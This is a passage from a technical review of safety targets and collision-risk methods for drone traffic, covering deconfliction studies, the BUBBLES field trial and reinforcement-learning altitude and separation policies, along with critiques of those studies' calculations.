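| BUBBLES | Deaths from mid-air collisions | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 13 deaths |
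| NASA, collision target | Collisions between drones | 10⁻⁷ | 5 collisions |
| NASA, looser ground target | Injuries on the ground from those collisions | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 766 injuries |
| NASA, stricter ground target | Injuries on the ground from those collisions | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 injuries |
| SORA, ground | Deaths on the ground | 10⁻⁶ | 51 deaths |
| SORA, air, mainly uncontrolled airspace | Collisions with crewed aircraft | 10⁻⁷ | 5 collisions |
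| SORA, air, mainly controlled airspace | Collisions with crewed aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 1 collision in 20 years |
| Drone swarm framework | Collisions involving several drones | 10⁻⁹ | 1 collision in 20 years |

An operator who follows the SORA places the flight in one of four air risk classes, from ARC-a to ARC-d, instead of calculating a collision rate and comparing it with these limits. The class depends on height, type of airspace, nearby airports and whether the ground below is urban, and it determines how good the drone's means of avoiding crewed aircraft must be. The Fukushima Robot Test Field's *無人航空機の運航リスク評価ガイドライン 付録５ 「戦術的対策」の性能要求とロバスト性* (2022), a Japanese guideline modelled on a SORA annex, expresses that requirement in numbers. The remaining collision risk must be at most 0.66 of the original in ARC-b, 0.33 in ARC-c and 0.1 in ARC-d. The guideline warns that the SORA had not yet explained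 these values in detail. When JARUS published the 2024 edition of the SORA, the annex on the theory behind the air-risk model was still in preparation, so the reasoning that connects the classes to 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ is hard to check.

### Converting deaths into collisions

To compare a limit on deaths with a limit on collisions, one needs to know how many people an average collision kills:

allowed collisions per flight hour = allowed deaths per flight hour / deaths per collision

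If nobody is on board, the deaths happen on the ground, and

deaths per collision = area hit by debris × people per unit area × chance that a hit is fatal.

Xue and colleagues estimated the ground area endangered by fragments when two 2 lb drones flying at 15 m/s collide at 400 ft. Without air resistance, the wreckage would hit the ground at about 51 m/s, six times the speed at which an intact drone would reach an FAA injury limit of 25 foot-pounds. Because energy rises with the square of speed, a fragment with one thirty-sixth of the drone's weight can still reach the limit, so each drone could produce at most 36 dangerous fragments. If each fragment endangers one square metre, the total for two drones is 72 m².

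This estimate is a worst case. Air resistance would slow small fragments a great deal, and no drone breaks into 36 equal pieces. The estimate also assumes everyone is outdoors.

For a city with 5,000 people per square mile, 72 m² of debris would hit an average of 0.14 people per collision. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one hit in ten is fatal. An average collision then kills 0.014 people, and the BUBBLES target allows

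2.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.014 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per flight hour,

or one collision every 56,000 flight hours. NASA's collision target allows one every 10 million. Over this city, NASA's target is 180 times stricter.

The next table repeats the calculation for the four population densities that Xue and colleagues considered. It uses recalculated values for the number of people hit, because their figures for suburban and urban areas (0.014 and 0.06) are about half of what their debris area and densities imply.

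| Area | People per square mile | People hit per collision | Collisions per flight hour allowed by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths | Collisions per flight hour allowed by 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100 | 0.003 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Suburban | 1,000 | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Urban | 5,000 | 0.14 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dense crowd | One per square metre | 72 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

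Over a dense crowd, the BUBBLES target instead becomes about three times stricter than NASA's. The two targets are equal when a collision kills 2.5 people on average. A collision between small drones could kill that many only over a crowd, but a collision with a light aircraft plausibly could. At that death toll, the BUBBLES limit on deaths allows nearly the same collision rate as the SORA figure of 10⁻⁷ for uncontrolled airspace.

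The chance that a hit is fatal and the share of people indoors matter as much as population density. EASA gives operators credit for shelter if the drone is unlikely to break through the roof of a house and most of the people below are inside. One step of credit corresponds to roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. Applying one step to the urban row would raise the allowed collision rate to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Two analysts could therefore start from the same target, make defensible choices about debris and shelter, and get collision limits that differ by a factor of ten or more.

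### Should the target be looser or stricter than for airliners?

NASA's collision target allows 40 times as many collisions per flight hour as the airliner target for vertical collision risk. The main argument for a looser target is that drones carry no people. A mid-air collision between two airliners can kill hundreds, while most collisions between small drones over a city would hit nobody, even on NASA's pessimistic debris estimate. Xue and colleagues consider injuries on the ground a more important measure than collisions, because drones are small and cheap.

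Under Xue and colleagues' looser ground target, an urban drone network would need no traffic management to protect people on the ground. They assume that drones with no deconfliction would collide 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour. Over the example city, those collisions would injure about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ people per flight hour, just under the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. They relate this limit to commercial aviation, but it is ten times the rate they quote for scheduled airlines, which is 0.15 per 100,000 flight hours. The airline rate counts fatal outcomes, whereas their target counts injuries.

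A strict target also requires large separation minima, which reduce the number of drones that fit into the airspace. The same concern appears in research on air taxis. *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 studies and found that researchers often rely on separation standards written for conventional aviation, which may be too conservative for dense traffic. It excluded small drones because their operational and safety requirements are so different.

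The people under a drone route, however, have not agreed to take a risk, and most of them gain nothing from a particular flight. JARUS chose its targets so that drones would endanger third parties no more than crewed aviation does. But a limit per flight hour does not limit deaths per year. At the traffic level in the first table, the SORA ground limit would permit 51 deaths a year, or 510 with ten times the traffic. More traffic can also raise the rate itself, since doubling the traffic in the same air roughly doubles the collisions per flight hour unless the traffic system improves.

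Crewed aircraft are another reason to set a strict target. Police and ambulance helicopters fly low over cities, and a drone that climbs to avoid another drone may enter their airspace. An allocator that meets a loose drone-to-drone target by spreading traffic upwards could increase the risk of hitting one. It would need a separate limit for collisions with crewed aircraft, because a combined figure could hide a rise in that risk if drone-to-drone collisions fell.

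Deaths per flight hour describes the harm best of the available units, because it distinguishes a collision over a river from one over a stadium, but collisions per flight hour is much easier to test. An authority could use both by setting a limit on deaths and publishing the corresponding collision rate for each type of area, as BUBBLES essentially did.

### How much does deconflicting flight plans help?

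Strategic deconfliction is the most studied part of drone traffic management. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (Evans, Egorov Nova and colleagues, 2023) reports Monte Carlo simulations of it for Airbus and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The Monte Carlo method involves running a simulation many times with random errors and counting the outcomes.

Each simulated operator reserved timed volumes of airspace along its planned route. If a new plan overlapped an approved one, the service delayed the new flight's departure. The drones flew at 15 m/s with random errors in speed, heading and altitude, so they sometimes left their reserved volumes.

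The simpler scenario had out-and-back flights spread evenly over a 25 by 25 km area. The more complex one used a 5 by 5 km part of Denver, with real warehouses as delivery hubs and real roads and railways as inspection routes. Half its flights were deliveries from these hubs. Across both scenarios, traffic ranged from 100 to 600 departures an hour. Each setting of the simpler scenario covered about 28,000 flight hours on average, and each setting of the Denver scenario about 400,000.

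Deconfliction cut collisions by about 99% in both scenarios, at every traffic density tested. It made little difference whether drones stayed inside their volumes 95% or 99% of the time. Participation mattered far more, with the safety benefit falling by 25% in the simple scenario and 41% in Denver when only 75% of flights took part. The Denver figure is close to the 44% loss expected if both drones in a pair have to take part, since 75% participation then protects only 56% of pairs.

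Evans and colleagues did not compare the 99% reduction with a risk target, although they suggest that an authority could cap traffic by setting an allowable number of collisions per year. Their graphs show the collisions that remain after deconfliction on a scale that starts at about 100 a year. If the busiest Denver scenario, with 600 departures an hour for ten hours a day, had 100 collisions a year and each flight lasted a full hour, the rate would be about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per flight hour, more than 400 times NASA's target. Shorter flights would make the rate higher. Meeting the target in that simulated city would require other measures in addition to deconflicting flight plans.

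Collisions were too rare under deconfliction to count reliably, so Evans and colleagues estimated them. They counted how often drones came within 42.5 m of each other and multiplied by 0.176, the share of such events that ended within 3 m when there was no deconfliction. This assumes that deconfliction makes close approaches rarer without changing their geometry. That assumption is uncertain because the approaches that remain under deconfliction come mainly from drones drifting out of neighbouring volumes, while those without deconfliction included drones whose planned paths crossed.

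Both distances are also purely horizontal, so a drone passing directly above another with ample vertical spacing would count as a collision. The study therefore provides little evidence about altitude layers, and an allocator's developer could not use this definition to show a benefit from separating drones vertically.

### A collision risk model for planned volumes

A reduction shown in simulation depends on the simulated drones, routes and weather. NASA researchers Xue, Kuo and colleagues proposed a test meant to apply to any deconfliction service in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (2024).

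The Reich model used for airliners is poorly suited to small drones because it requires nearly parallel routes, constant speeds and enough traffic data to fit error distributions. Small drones typically fly for 20 to 30 minutes in whatever direction the mission requires, and there is little data on them. Authorities need to understand the collision risk before they permit routine flights, but only routine flights will produce representative data.

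The new model starts from the volumes that operators already share under the ASTM standard. The standard requires a drone to be inside its volumes for at least 95% of its flight time, but does not limit how far outside them it may be the rest of the time. Xue and colleagues propose also requiring a drone's positions to follow a stated distribution, and they use the normal distribution in their calculations.

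With that assumption, the calculation for a pair of volumes goes as follows:

1. Replace each volume with an ellipsoid that describes where the drone is likely to be. For box-shaped volumes, do the calculation once with ellipsoids that fit inside the boxes and once with ellipsoids that enclose them, and average the results.
2. Combine the two position distributions into a distribution of the distance between the drones.
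3. Calculate the probability P that one drone is inside the other's collision zone, a cylinder with a radius of 10 ft and a height of 10 ft.
4. Multiply P by the time t, in hours, for which both volumes are active.

The results for all pairs are then added up and divided by the total flight time of all drones:

R = Σ(P · t) / ΣT

A service passes if R does not exceed the target over a set of test cases that represent the expected traffic. After approval, operators would keep recording drone positions to check that the 95% figure and the assumed distribution hold.

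Xue and colleagues tried the model on pairs of volumes that did not overlap in space but were active for the same 60 seconds. Assuming one hour of total flight time, R for two volumes at an acute angle was 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ without a gap and 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ with a 500 ft gap. For two parallel volumes side by side, it was 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ without a gap and 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a 100 ft gap. These reductions are a good reason to use buffers, which the ASTM standard does not require. Without a gap, two parallel plans can comply with the standard and still carry 66 times the risk of two angled ones, so the choice of test cases could decide whether a service passes.

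The formula for R has a problem with its units, however. P is the probability that two drones overlap at a given moment, so P · t is the expected time they spend overlapping. Dividing by flight time gives the share of flight time spent in overlap. Xue and colleagues treat this share as the number of collisions per flight hour, but it must first be divided by how long an overlap lasts. Airliner models do this by including the aircraft's relative speeds. If two drones close at 5 m/s, an overlap lasts about one second, or 1/3,600 of an hour, so the angled pair with the 500 ft gap would have 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per flight hour. That is 450 times the 10⁻⁷ target, whereas the uncorrected figure is an eighth of the target.

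This correction weakens the comparison with a target more than the comparison between layouts and buffers. The method is also limited to airspace where plans may not overlap at all, which Xue and colleagues say can support only low-density traffic. They demonstrated it on single pairs of volumes and did not test a working deconfliction service on a full set of cases.

### When drones leave their plans

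The 2024 method covers drones that roughly follow their plans. In 2025, Xue and colleagues studied "off-nominal" flights, in which a drone departs from its plan and its reserved volumes stop being valid. They asked how common such flights can become before deconflicting plans is no longer enough. Past that point, operators would also need conformance monitoring for situational awareness, the ASTM standard's term for a service that detects the departure, tells other operators and updates the volumes.

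The analysis makes generous assumptions about the services. It assumes that deconfliction eliminates collision risk while all the volumes are valid. It also assumes that when a drone goes off-nominal, the monitoring service instantly publishes new volumes and the resulting conflicts disappear at once. Without working deconfliction, it assumes that drones collide at a rate P₀, set at 10⁻⁴ in the main case.

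Suppose one flight in x goes off-nominal, at a random moment. On average this spoils half of its volumes, so the chance that a given volume is invalid is about 1/(2x). With m flights in an hour there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, each with two flights that must be valid. Xue and colleagues take the probability that deconfliction is effective to be

(1 − 1/(2x))^(m(m − 1)).

For a target T much smaller than P₀, the highest acceptable share of off-nominal flights is then approximately

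1/x ≈ 2T / (P₀ · m(m − 1)).

With a target of 10⁻⁷ and 50 flights an hour, the limit is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, or one off-nominal flight in 1.2 million. Xue and colleagues conclude with a limit of 10⁻⁸, but the formula gives a value that low only if P₀ is about 100 times higher. Either limit would be extremely hard for small drones to meet. By this reasoning, almost any real network would need more than deconflicted plans.

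The result is so strict because the model assumes that one errant drone removes the protection of every other flight. In fact, if one of 50 drones strays, the plans of the other 49 still do not overlap. A less pessimistic calculation would remove protection only from pairs that include an invalid volume, about 1/x of all pairs. The collision risk would then be P₀/x. The limit would be one off-nominal flight in 1,000 and would not depend directly on the number of flights, although more traffic would still tighten it by raising P₀.

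These two answers differ by a factor of about 1,200, so the study does not settle when monitoring becomes necessary. Settling that would require measuring the rate of off-nominal flights and the collision rate without deconfliction, P₀. The second is as uncertain as the first. Xue and colleagues also ran the analysis with P₀ at 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, values a factor of 10,000 apart. According to them, the safety case in the ASTM standard credits strategic deconfliction with reducing collision risk by two to three orders of magnitude. Starting from 10⁻⁴, a reduction of three orders would just reach the 10⁻⁷ target, while the 99% reduction that Evans and colleagues found would miss it by a factor of ten.

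### BUBBLES in the air

BUBBLES addressed separation during flight, and its collision model treats safety functions as a series of barriers. A conflict becomes a collision only if it gets past all of them, so

collision rate = conflict rate × share that passes barrier 1 × share that passes barrier 2 × …

The model can calculate how effective the barriers must be to meet a maximum collision rate for a type of airspace. To measure progress towards a collision, the project surrounded each drone with nested protection volumes. For one common class of drone in the trial, a tactical conflict began at 277 m horizontally and 23 m vertically, a loss of separation at 96 m and 12 m, an imminent collision at 59 m and 8 m, and a near mid-air collision at 7.6 m and 2.3 m.

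Claramunt Puchol and colleagues flew the 14 drones over 15 km² of countryside around a medium-sized village. This was slightly under one drone per square kilometre, which they considered representative of medium to high density in future traffic. The drones carried out missions such as deliveries, railway inspection and crop surveys, and the organisers deliberately provoked some of the conflicts. When the software detected a conflict, it advised the higher drone's pilot to climb and the lower drone's pilot to descend.

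| Test | Heights | Conflicts | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autopilot, with plans deconflicted before take-off | 27 | 83 s |
| 2 | Manual, in layers at 30, 70 and 110 m | 109 | 48 s |
| 3 | Manual, all between 65 and 75 m | 76 | 38 s |
| 4 | Manual, any height | 158 | 22 s |

Of the 370 conflicts, 18 led to a loss of separation or worse. Seven of these became at least an imminent collision, and two became near mid-air collisions. No drones collided. One of the two near mid-air collisions involved drones that had the same take-off point and were in conflict from the start.

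Many conflicts would have ended harmlessly without the alerts, so Claramunt Puchol and colleagues overstate the alerts' effect when they conclude that these prevented more than 95% of conflicts from getting worse. The outer volume is almost three times as wide as the distance for loss of separation and twice as high. If drones had passed at random distances within it, only about 18% would have lost separation. The trial had no comparison flights without alerts, so a more reasonable reading is that the share of conflicts leading to a loss of separation fell from something like 18% to 5%.

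The evidence on layers is also weaker than it looks. Claramunt Puchol and colleagues report that assigned layers halved the number of conflicts compared with free heights, but this was true only in test 3, where all the drones shared one layer. With three layers the reduction was 31%, although a simulated tracking failure during that test enlarged the separation minima and added conflicts. Three layers should produce fewer conflicts than one, for the reasons Sunil and colleagues worked out for airliners. Each arrangement was run only once, with provoked conflicts and different pilot behaviour, so the tests cannot show whether drones are an exception.

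The trial was very small for testing a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ fatalities per flight hour. The recordings cover about two hours on one day in April 2022, or fewer than 30 flight hours across all 14 drones. They show that the software detected conflicts and adjusted the minima, but the last barrier in the model is based on only two events. CORDIS reports that by the end of the project the concept had passed level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale but had not fully reached level 4. The team proposed a follow-up project to take it to level 7.

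Each drone in the trial also reported its height above its own take-off point, which is a problem for any system that separates drones by height. Two drones that both report 70 m are at different altitudes if one took off from higher ground, and a 12 m difference in terrain is enough to use up the entire vertical minimum for loss of separation. Claramunt Puchol and colleagues call for a common altitude reference. Airliners have long used pressure altitude for this purpose.

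## What do learned altitude-allocation policies do, and what have their tests measured?

Researchers have trained policies for three kinds of altitude decision: which directions of travel each layer admits, when a drone should change layer, and which level each aircraft should fly at from moment to moment. They trained and tested all the policies in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. In the tests, they mostly counted conflicts and losses of separation, and the learned policies usually had fewer than the rules chosen for comparison. The clearest exception is a test against a rule designed to prevent all losses of separation.

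### Assigning directions to layers

A 2022 policy from Delft sets how many layers each direction of travel receives. It plans for six layers above a grid of San Francisco streets before any drone takes off, and it assumes complete knowledge of the coming traffic. Its 22 inputs are the numbers of drones that will be flying east, south, west and north at four moments five minutes apart, and the number already in each layer. It outputs a score for each of the 24 pairings of a direction with a layer, then assigns each layer to the direction with the highest score.

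The Delft group trained with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates the reward that will follow. Training shifts the choices towards higher estimates. The group compared a reward that deducted a point per conflict with one that deducted a point per loss of separation. They tested each reward with and without Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a rule-based method of resolving conflicts that many of these studies use for comparison. MVP predicts where two drones will be closest and moves them apart by the shortest way out of the conflict.

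Without MVP, losses of separation were common enough to learn from, while training with the conflict-based reward never settled on a good policy in 100,000 runs. With MVP, losses of separation became too rare to guide training, and the conflict-based reward worked better. Collisions are far rarer still, so training a policy directly on them would run into the same difficulty.

The group then tested the policy trained with MVP on 225 one-hour traffic scenarios it had not trained on. At all three traffic densities, the policy had fewer conflicts and losses of separation than a fixed order of directions. But the remaining losses were concentrated by altitude. The highest number plotted for any one altitude was 7,519, against 3,128 with the fixed order. The policy often gave four or five of the six layers to a single direction, and the safety check then put every missing direction into the last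 layer.

The benefit also depended on MVP. With MVP switched off in the training scenarios, this policy did worse than the fixed order. It had given the most room to the directions where MVP worked poorly and relied on MVP to resolve conflicts in the rest. An authority that approved such a policy would in effect also be approving one method of resolving conflicts, and changing that method could undo the benefit. The tests also did not cover switching between arrangements during the day, which would require many cruising drones to climb or descend at once.

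### Deciding when to change layer

*Using Reinforcement Learning in a Layered Airspace to Improve Layer Change Decision* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) gives each direction sets of three layers and trains two modules to manage the moves between them. The decision module picks one of the three layers when a drone enters the airspace or is about to turn. It takes as input the drone's speed, its current layer and the number of waypoints until its next turn. For each candidate layer, it also takes the number of drones there and how soon the drone would lose separation with the one ahead and the one behind.

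The execution module controls the move itself. It can send the drone into the next layer, keep it in its current layer for five seconds at the same speed, or change its speed by 2 m/s in either direction. Both modules lose one point per conflict and ten per loss of separation. These penalties also cover events involving other drones in the affected layer, because a drone that merges into a tight gap can force those behind it to brake one after another. The execution module also gains a point for each completed move.

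Ribeiro and colleagues trained both modules with DDPG on one traffic scenario with 100 simultaneous drones. They tested them on 75 traffic patterns at each of three densities: 50, 100 and 150 simultaneous drones over about 5.9 km². They ran each one-hour test three times, for a total of roughly 67,500 flight hours per method. Even the lowest density, about nine drones per square kilometre, was roughly nine times the density in the trial near Valencia.

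Each module reduced both conflicts and losses of separation compared with hand-written rules. But the rules were an undemanding comparison, because they sent all cruising drones to the lowest layer of each set and kept the other two for avoiding conflicts and for turning. The decision module could use all three for cruising, so some of its advantage may come from spreading the traffic out. Ribeiro and colleagues draw a simple guideline from the module's behaviour, that drones about to turn should go in the outer layers. A hand-written rule that did this might have come much closer to the learned result, but they did not test one.

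Adding the execution module to the decision module increased conflicts and losses of separation in some patterns where all the drones started in the same direction and turned several times. Drones waiting for safe gaps stayed bunched together for longer. But the execution module helped at medium and high density in the most dangerous pattern, in which every drone started north and made four left turns.

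The decision module alone also had more severe losses of separation, meaning that the drones came closer to each other. The tested version was trained with a reward that ignored conflicts in the layers a drone crosses on its way to its target. This slightly reduced the total number of conflicts, because the module learned mainly to spread out cruising traffic, but the reward did not penalize close passes during the crossing. Adding the execution module brought the severity back to about the level of the hand-written rules. Fewer but closer losses of separation could mean more collisions or fewer, so collision risk cannot be determined from the number of losses alone.

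### An attempt to explain learned manoeuvres

The layer-change modules also show how hard it is to say why a policy acts as it does. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the gap in the target layer influenced the execution module most, but the module still sometimes sent drones into small gaps, and no single input explained why. A year later, Groot and colleagues set out to explain such policies by plotting their behaviour.

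Four policies were trained to guide drones climbing or descending through layers 25 ft thick. They differed in what they could control: vertical speed only, vertical and horizontal speed, horizontal speed and heading, or all three. Every 1.5 seconds, a policy received the drone's own speeds, its remaining height to the target layer, and data on five nearby drones, including how soon and how closely each would pass. The reward was +1 for reaching the layer and −1 for a loss of separation. The training algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, also rewards varied actions so that the policy explores more options.

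The simulated airspace held 188 drones per square nautical mile, or about 55 per square kilometre (the paper swaps the units). About 5% of the drones were changing layer at any time, and the cruising drones never gave way to them.

Groot and colleagues drew heat maps of each policy's average action against how soon and how close another drone would pass. The policy that controlled only vertical speed changed its behaviour sharply at a predicted distance of 50 m, the horizontal separation minimum, so it was mostly reacting to conflicts. Policies that could change the horizontal path began to act while the predicted distance was still above 50 m. Groot and colleagues suggest building this preventive behaviour into ordinary rules, which would be easier to explain.

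That seems a better use of the heat maps than approving the policy itself. They plot average actions against two of a policy's many inputs, so a rare and dangerous action could easily not show up in them.

All four learned policies reduced losses of separation compared with doing nothing. Only one, which controlled horizontal speed and heading but not vertical speed, beat MVP. It did so by avoiding more conflicts, although a larger share of its conflicts ended in a loss of separation (0.33%, against 0.15% for MVP). The policy with all three controls could have produced the same maneuvers as any of the others, but it performed worse than the best of them. Groot and colleagues think it needed more training or had converged on a mediocre solution.

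Two of the policies also climbed and descended slowly. According to Groot and colleagues, slow manoeuvres reduce losses per unit of time but not per manoeuvre, because each manoeuvre takes longer. A policy could therefore look safer per flight hour only because its drones spend more time between layers.

### Choosing a level during flight

In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), Murthy, Gao and colleagues trained a policy that can change an aircraft's altitude level throughout its flight. (UAM stands for urban air mobility, which includes air taxis.) They simulated 136 aircraft over South Austin, Texas, on fixed routes between ten landing sites. The aircraft could fly at five levels, 500 ft apart, from 1,000 to 3,000 ft. The simulated aircraft performed like a light helicopter and made as much noise as a NASA design for an electric air taxi, so the results apply to small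 drones only indirectly.

Each aircraft carries an identical copy of the policy. The input includes the aircraft's altitude, any change of level in progress, its previous action and the number of climbs it has made. For each neighbour within 2.5 km, the input also includes the relative altitude, the horizontal distance and the neighbour's previous action. It leaves out the neighbour's heading and speed, so the input at any given moment does not show whether the neighbour is approaching or flying away. The aircraft can climb one level, descend one level or stay, and it must finish one change before starting another.

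Murthy and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In their main experiments, they trained and tested on the same scenario, with the same aircraft taking off at the same times. To see whether the policies had only learned that scenario, they generated 20 variations in the number of flights and the departure times. They trained new policies on some of these variations, rewarding only separation, and tested those policies on the rest.

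| Scenarios used in training | Losses of separation per training scenario | Losses of separation per unseen scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 15 | 1.37 | 1.02 |

Murthy and colleagues found that more varied training closed the gap between familiar and unseen traffic, but it did not make unseen traffic safer. The policy trained on a single scenario had the lowest average in unseen traffic. The standard deviations were all larger than the averages, so the differences may be due to chance.

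Murthy and colleagues wrote a simple round-robin rule that assigns levels as aircraft approach an intersection, admits one stream of traffic at a time and makes the others wait outside. The rule had no losses of separation across the 20 scenarios, whereas a learned policy with a small weight on noise averaged 4.3 per scenario.

The rule achieved this by making aircraft hover for an average of 93 seconds, which lengthened the average trip from 585 to 635 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for small drones that can hover, but fixed-wing drones could not use the rule in this form. The learned policy avoided the wait but made each aircraft climb an average of 10.6 times per trip, compared with 1.5 under the rule. That is about one climb every 55 seconds, with descents in between. Layers protect aircraft least when they are changing level.

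### When quiet outweighs separation

The reward in this study is a weighted sum of terms for separation, noise and energy, and Murthy and colleagues varied the weights. With the energy weight at zero and the other two adding up to 1, a high separation weight spread the aircraft evenly over the five levels. With somewhat more weight on noise, aircraft climbed to the quietest level (3,000 ft), descended to avoid conflicts and then climbed back. Once the separation weight fell to about 0.8, they stayed at 3,000 ft despite persistent conflicts, and losses of separation increased.

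A weight of 0.8 may sound as if separation counts four times as much as noise, but that depends on how the designers define the two terms. The separation term is

−min(C/10, 1)

where C measures crowding at the aircraft's own level. Each neighbour within 150 m adds 1 to C, and the contribution falls steadily to zero at 2.5 km. The noise penalty runs from 0 at 3,000 ft to 1 at 1,000 ft. (The published formula gives it a positive sign, which would reward noise, but the trained behaviour shows that it acts as a penalty.)

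With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one neighbour within 150 m at the same level costs an aircraft

0.8 × 1/10 = 0.08 points per time step.

By the study's noise formula, flying at 2,000 ft carries a noise penalty of about 0.39, which costs

0.2 × 0.39 ≈ 0.08 points per time step.

The penalty for a loss of separation is thus no greater than the penalty for flying alone at 2,000 ft for the same length of time. Descending only to 2,500 ft carries a penalty of about 0.04, but this applies for as long as the aircraft stays down, while an encounter at a crossing is brief. The separation penalty also stops rising once aircraft are within 150 m of each other, so passing at 140 m is penalized as heavily as a collision. The policy learned to avoid crowding, which is related to collision risk but distinct from it.

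The threshold of 0.8 is therefore specific to this formula. An earlier version of the work, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (Murthy, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), counted every neighbour at the same level in full, even one 2 km away. The network and the number of aircraft were the same, but noise did not dominate until the separation weight fell to 0.3. An authority could not make such policies safe by prescribing a minimum weight, because the same weight can produce very different behaviour under different formulas.

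Saving energy was easier to reconcile with separation. Each extra 500 ft of altitude added about 5% to a trip's energy use, so aircraft stayed low unless traffic required them to climb. Noise and energy goals conflicted almost completely, since the quietest level took the most energy to reach.

Designers can avoid reducing separation to cut noise by making separation a fixed constraint instead of a term in the reward. *Noise-Aware Fleet Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility with Alternative Flight Paths* (Chen, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2026) does this with an optimisation program, not a learned policy. The program chooses routes, cruise altitudes and departure times together, and rejects any plan in which two aircraft cruising at the same altitude come too close. Noise affects only the choice among the remaining plans. In a case study of Stockholm, modelled noise was 15% lower with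 four routes between each pair of landing sites than with one.

The guarantee doesn't cover take-off and landing, which Chen and colleagues leave out of the separation test, and the program requires all flight requests in advance. An allocator that acts during flight would have to enforce the constraint on positions it can only estimate.

### Fleets with different policies

Every aircraft in Murthy and colleagues' simulations ran the same policy, but competing companies over a real city might each train their own and keep it secret. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two such companies with ten delivery drones each over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Their policies change only speed, but altitude allocators raise the same question of how separately trained policies interact.

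The drones flew four fixed routes that merged at two points and crossed at a third. Each company trained its policy with a PPO-based method, using only its own drones' experience. The reward penalised close approaches most heavily, and speed changes and lost time less. Sharifi and colleagues compared these policies with carefully improved hand-written rules, first when one company's drones were slower and had shorter-range sensors, and then when all the drones were identical.

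The tests counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs), defined as passing within 100 m. BUBBLES used a horizontal distance of 7.6 m to define an NMAC, so it would have classed most of these events as no worse than a loss of separation. The table gives NMACs per simulated episode. In some rows, the published total is slightly higher than the sum of its parts.

| Drones | Policies of the two fleets | NMACs within a fleet | NMACs between fleets | Total | Average reward (scaled) |
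|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Rules and rules | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.77 | −3.15 |
| Different | Learned and learned | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 | −1.41 |
| Different | Learned and rules | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | −1.76 |
| Identical | Rules and rules | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.53 | −3.27 |
| Identical | Learned and learned | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| Identical | Learned and rules | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −1.87 |

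Sharifi and colleagues emphasise that two learned policies did better than two sets of rules. Nearly all of that improvement came from fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) between drones of the same company. Compared with rules, the learned policies cut NMACs within fleets by 90% when the drones differed and by 83% when they were identical, but cut those between fleets by only 40% and 13%. A test in which every drone carries the same policy would miss most of the remaining risk.

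Pairing a learned policy with rules was safest, perhaps because fixed rules are easier to adapt to than another policy that is still learning. The lowest figure, 0.006, is based on very few events, about two NMACs in the 300 evaluation episodes, or nine if each of the five separately trained versions flew 300.

Two learned policies used together received a higher reward than a learned policy paired with rules, despite having more near mid-air collisions (NMACs), because their drones changed speed more efficiently. A rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when separation is the largest term in the reward.

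The interaction also affected the companies unequally. When both used learned policies, the company with the weaker drones averaged 8.9 minutes per delivery, while its competitor averaged 7.2. Slower drones explain at least part of this gap, since it was similar when both companies used rules.

### Other recent work on separation

Much of the recent research on learned separation studies policies that control speed or heading instead of altitude. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) presents a policy whose only commands are to slow down, hold speed or speed up. If speed changes don't keep aircraft apart, an onboard collision avoidance system commands one to climb or descend. In layered airspace, that maneuver could take the aircraft into a layer that an allocator had assigned to other traffic.

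Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026) deliberately left altitude out of the policy in *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noting that Europe's 120 m height limit for drones gives little vertical room. The policy merges ten drones into a single line for landing. It reduced losses of separation compared with no intervention, but was less safe than MVP because it did badly in a few outlying scenarios. MVP had some advantage, since it could issue commands every 10 seconds and the learned policy only every 50. The outliers still matter because a few bad scenarios can account for most of the collision risk.

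Learned policies may have an advantage when position data are inaccurate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the positions that drones reported, and a learned policy consistently had fewer losses of separation than MVP. Including these errors in training made little difference. This policy, too, controlled speed and heading, so the result does not show how errors in height would affect an altitude allocator.

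### What the tests covered

The next table compares the tests of the altitude policies and of the mixed fleets.

| Study | What the policy controls | Safety measures | Size of test | Traffic | Sensing and wind errors | Rule-based comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft structuring policy | Directions allowed in each layer | Conflicts, losses of separation and their severity | 225 one-hour scenarios, three repetitions | Three densities | None described | Fixed order of directions |
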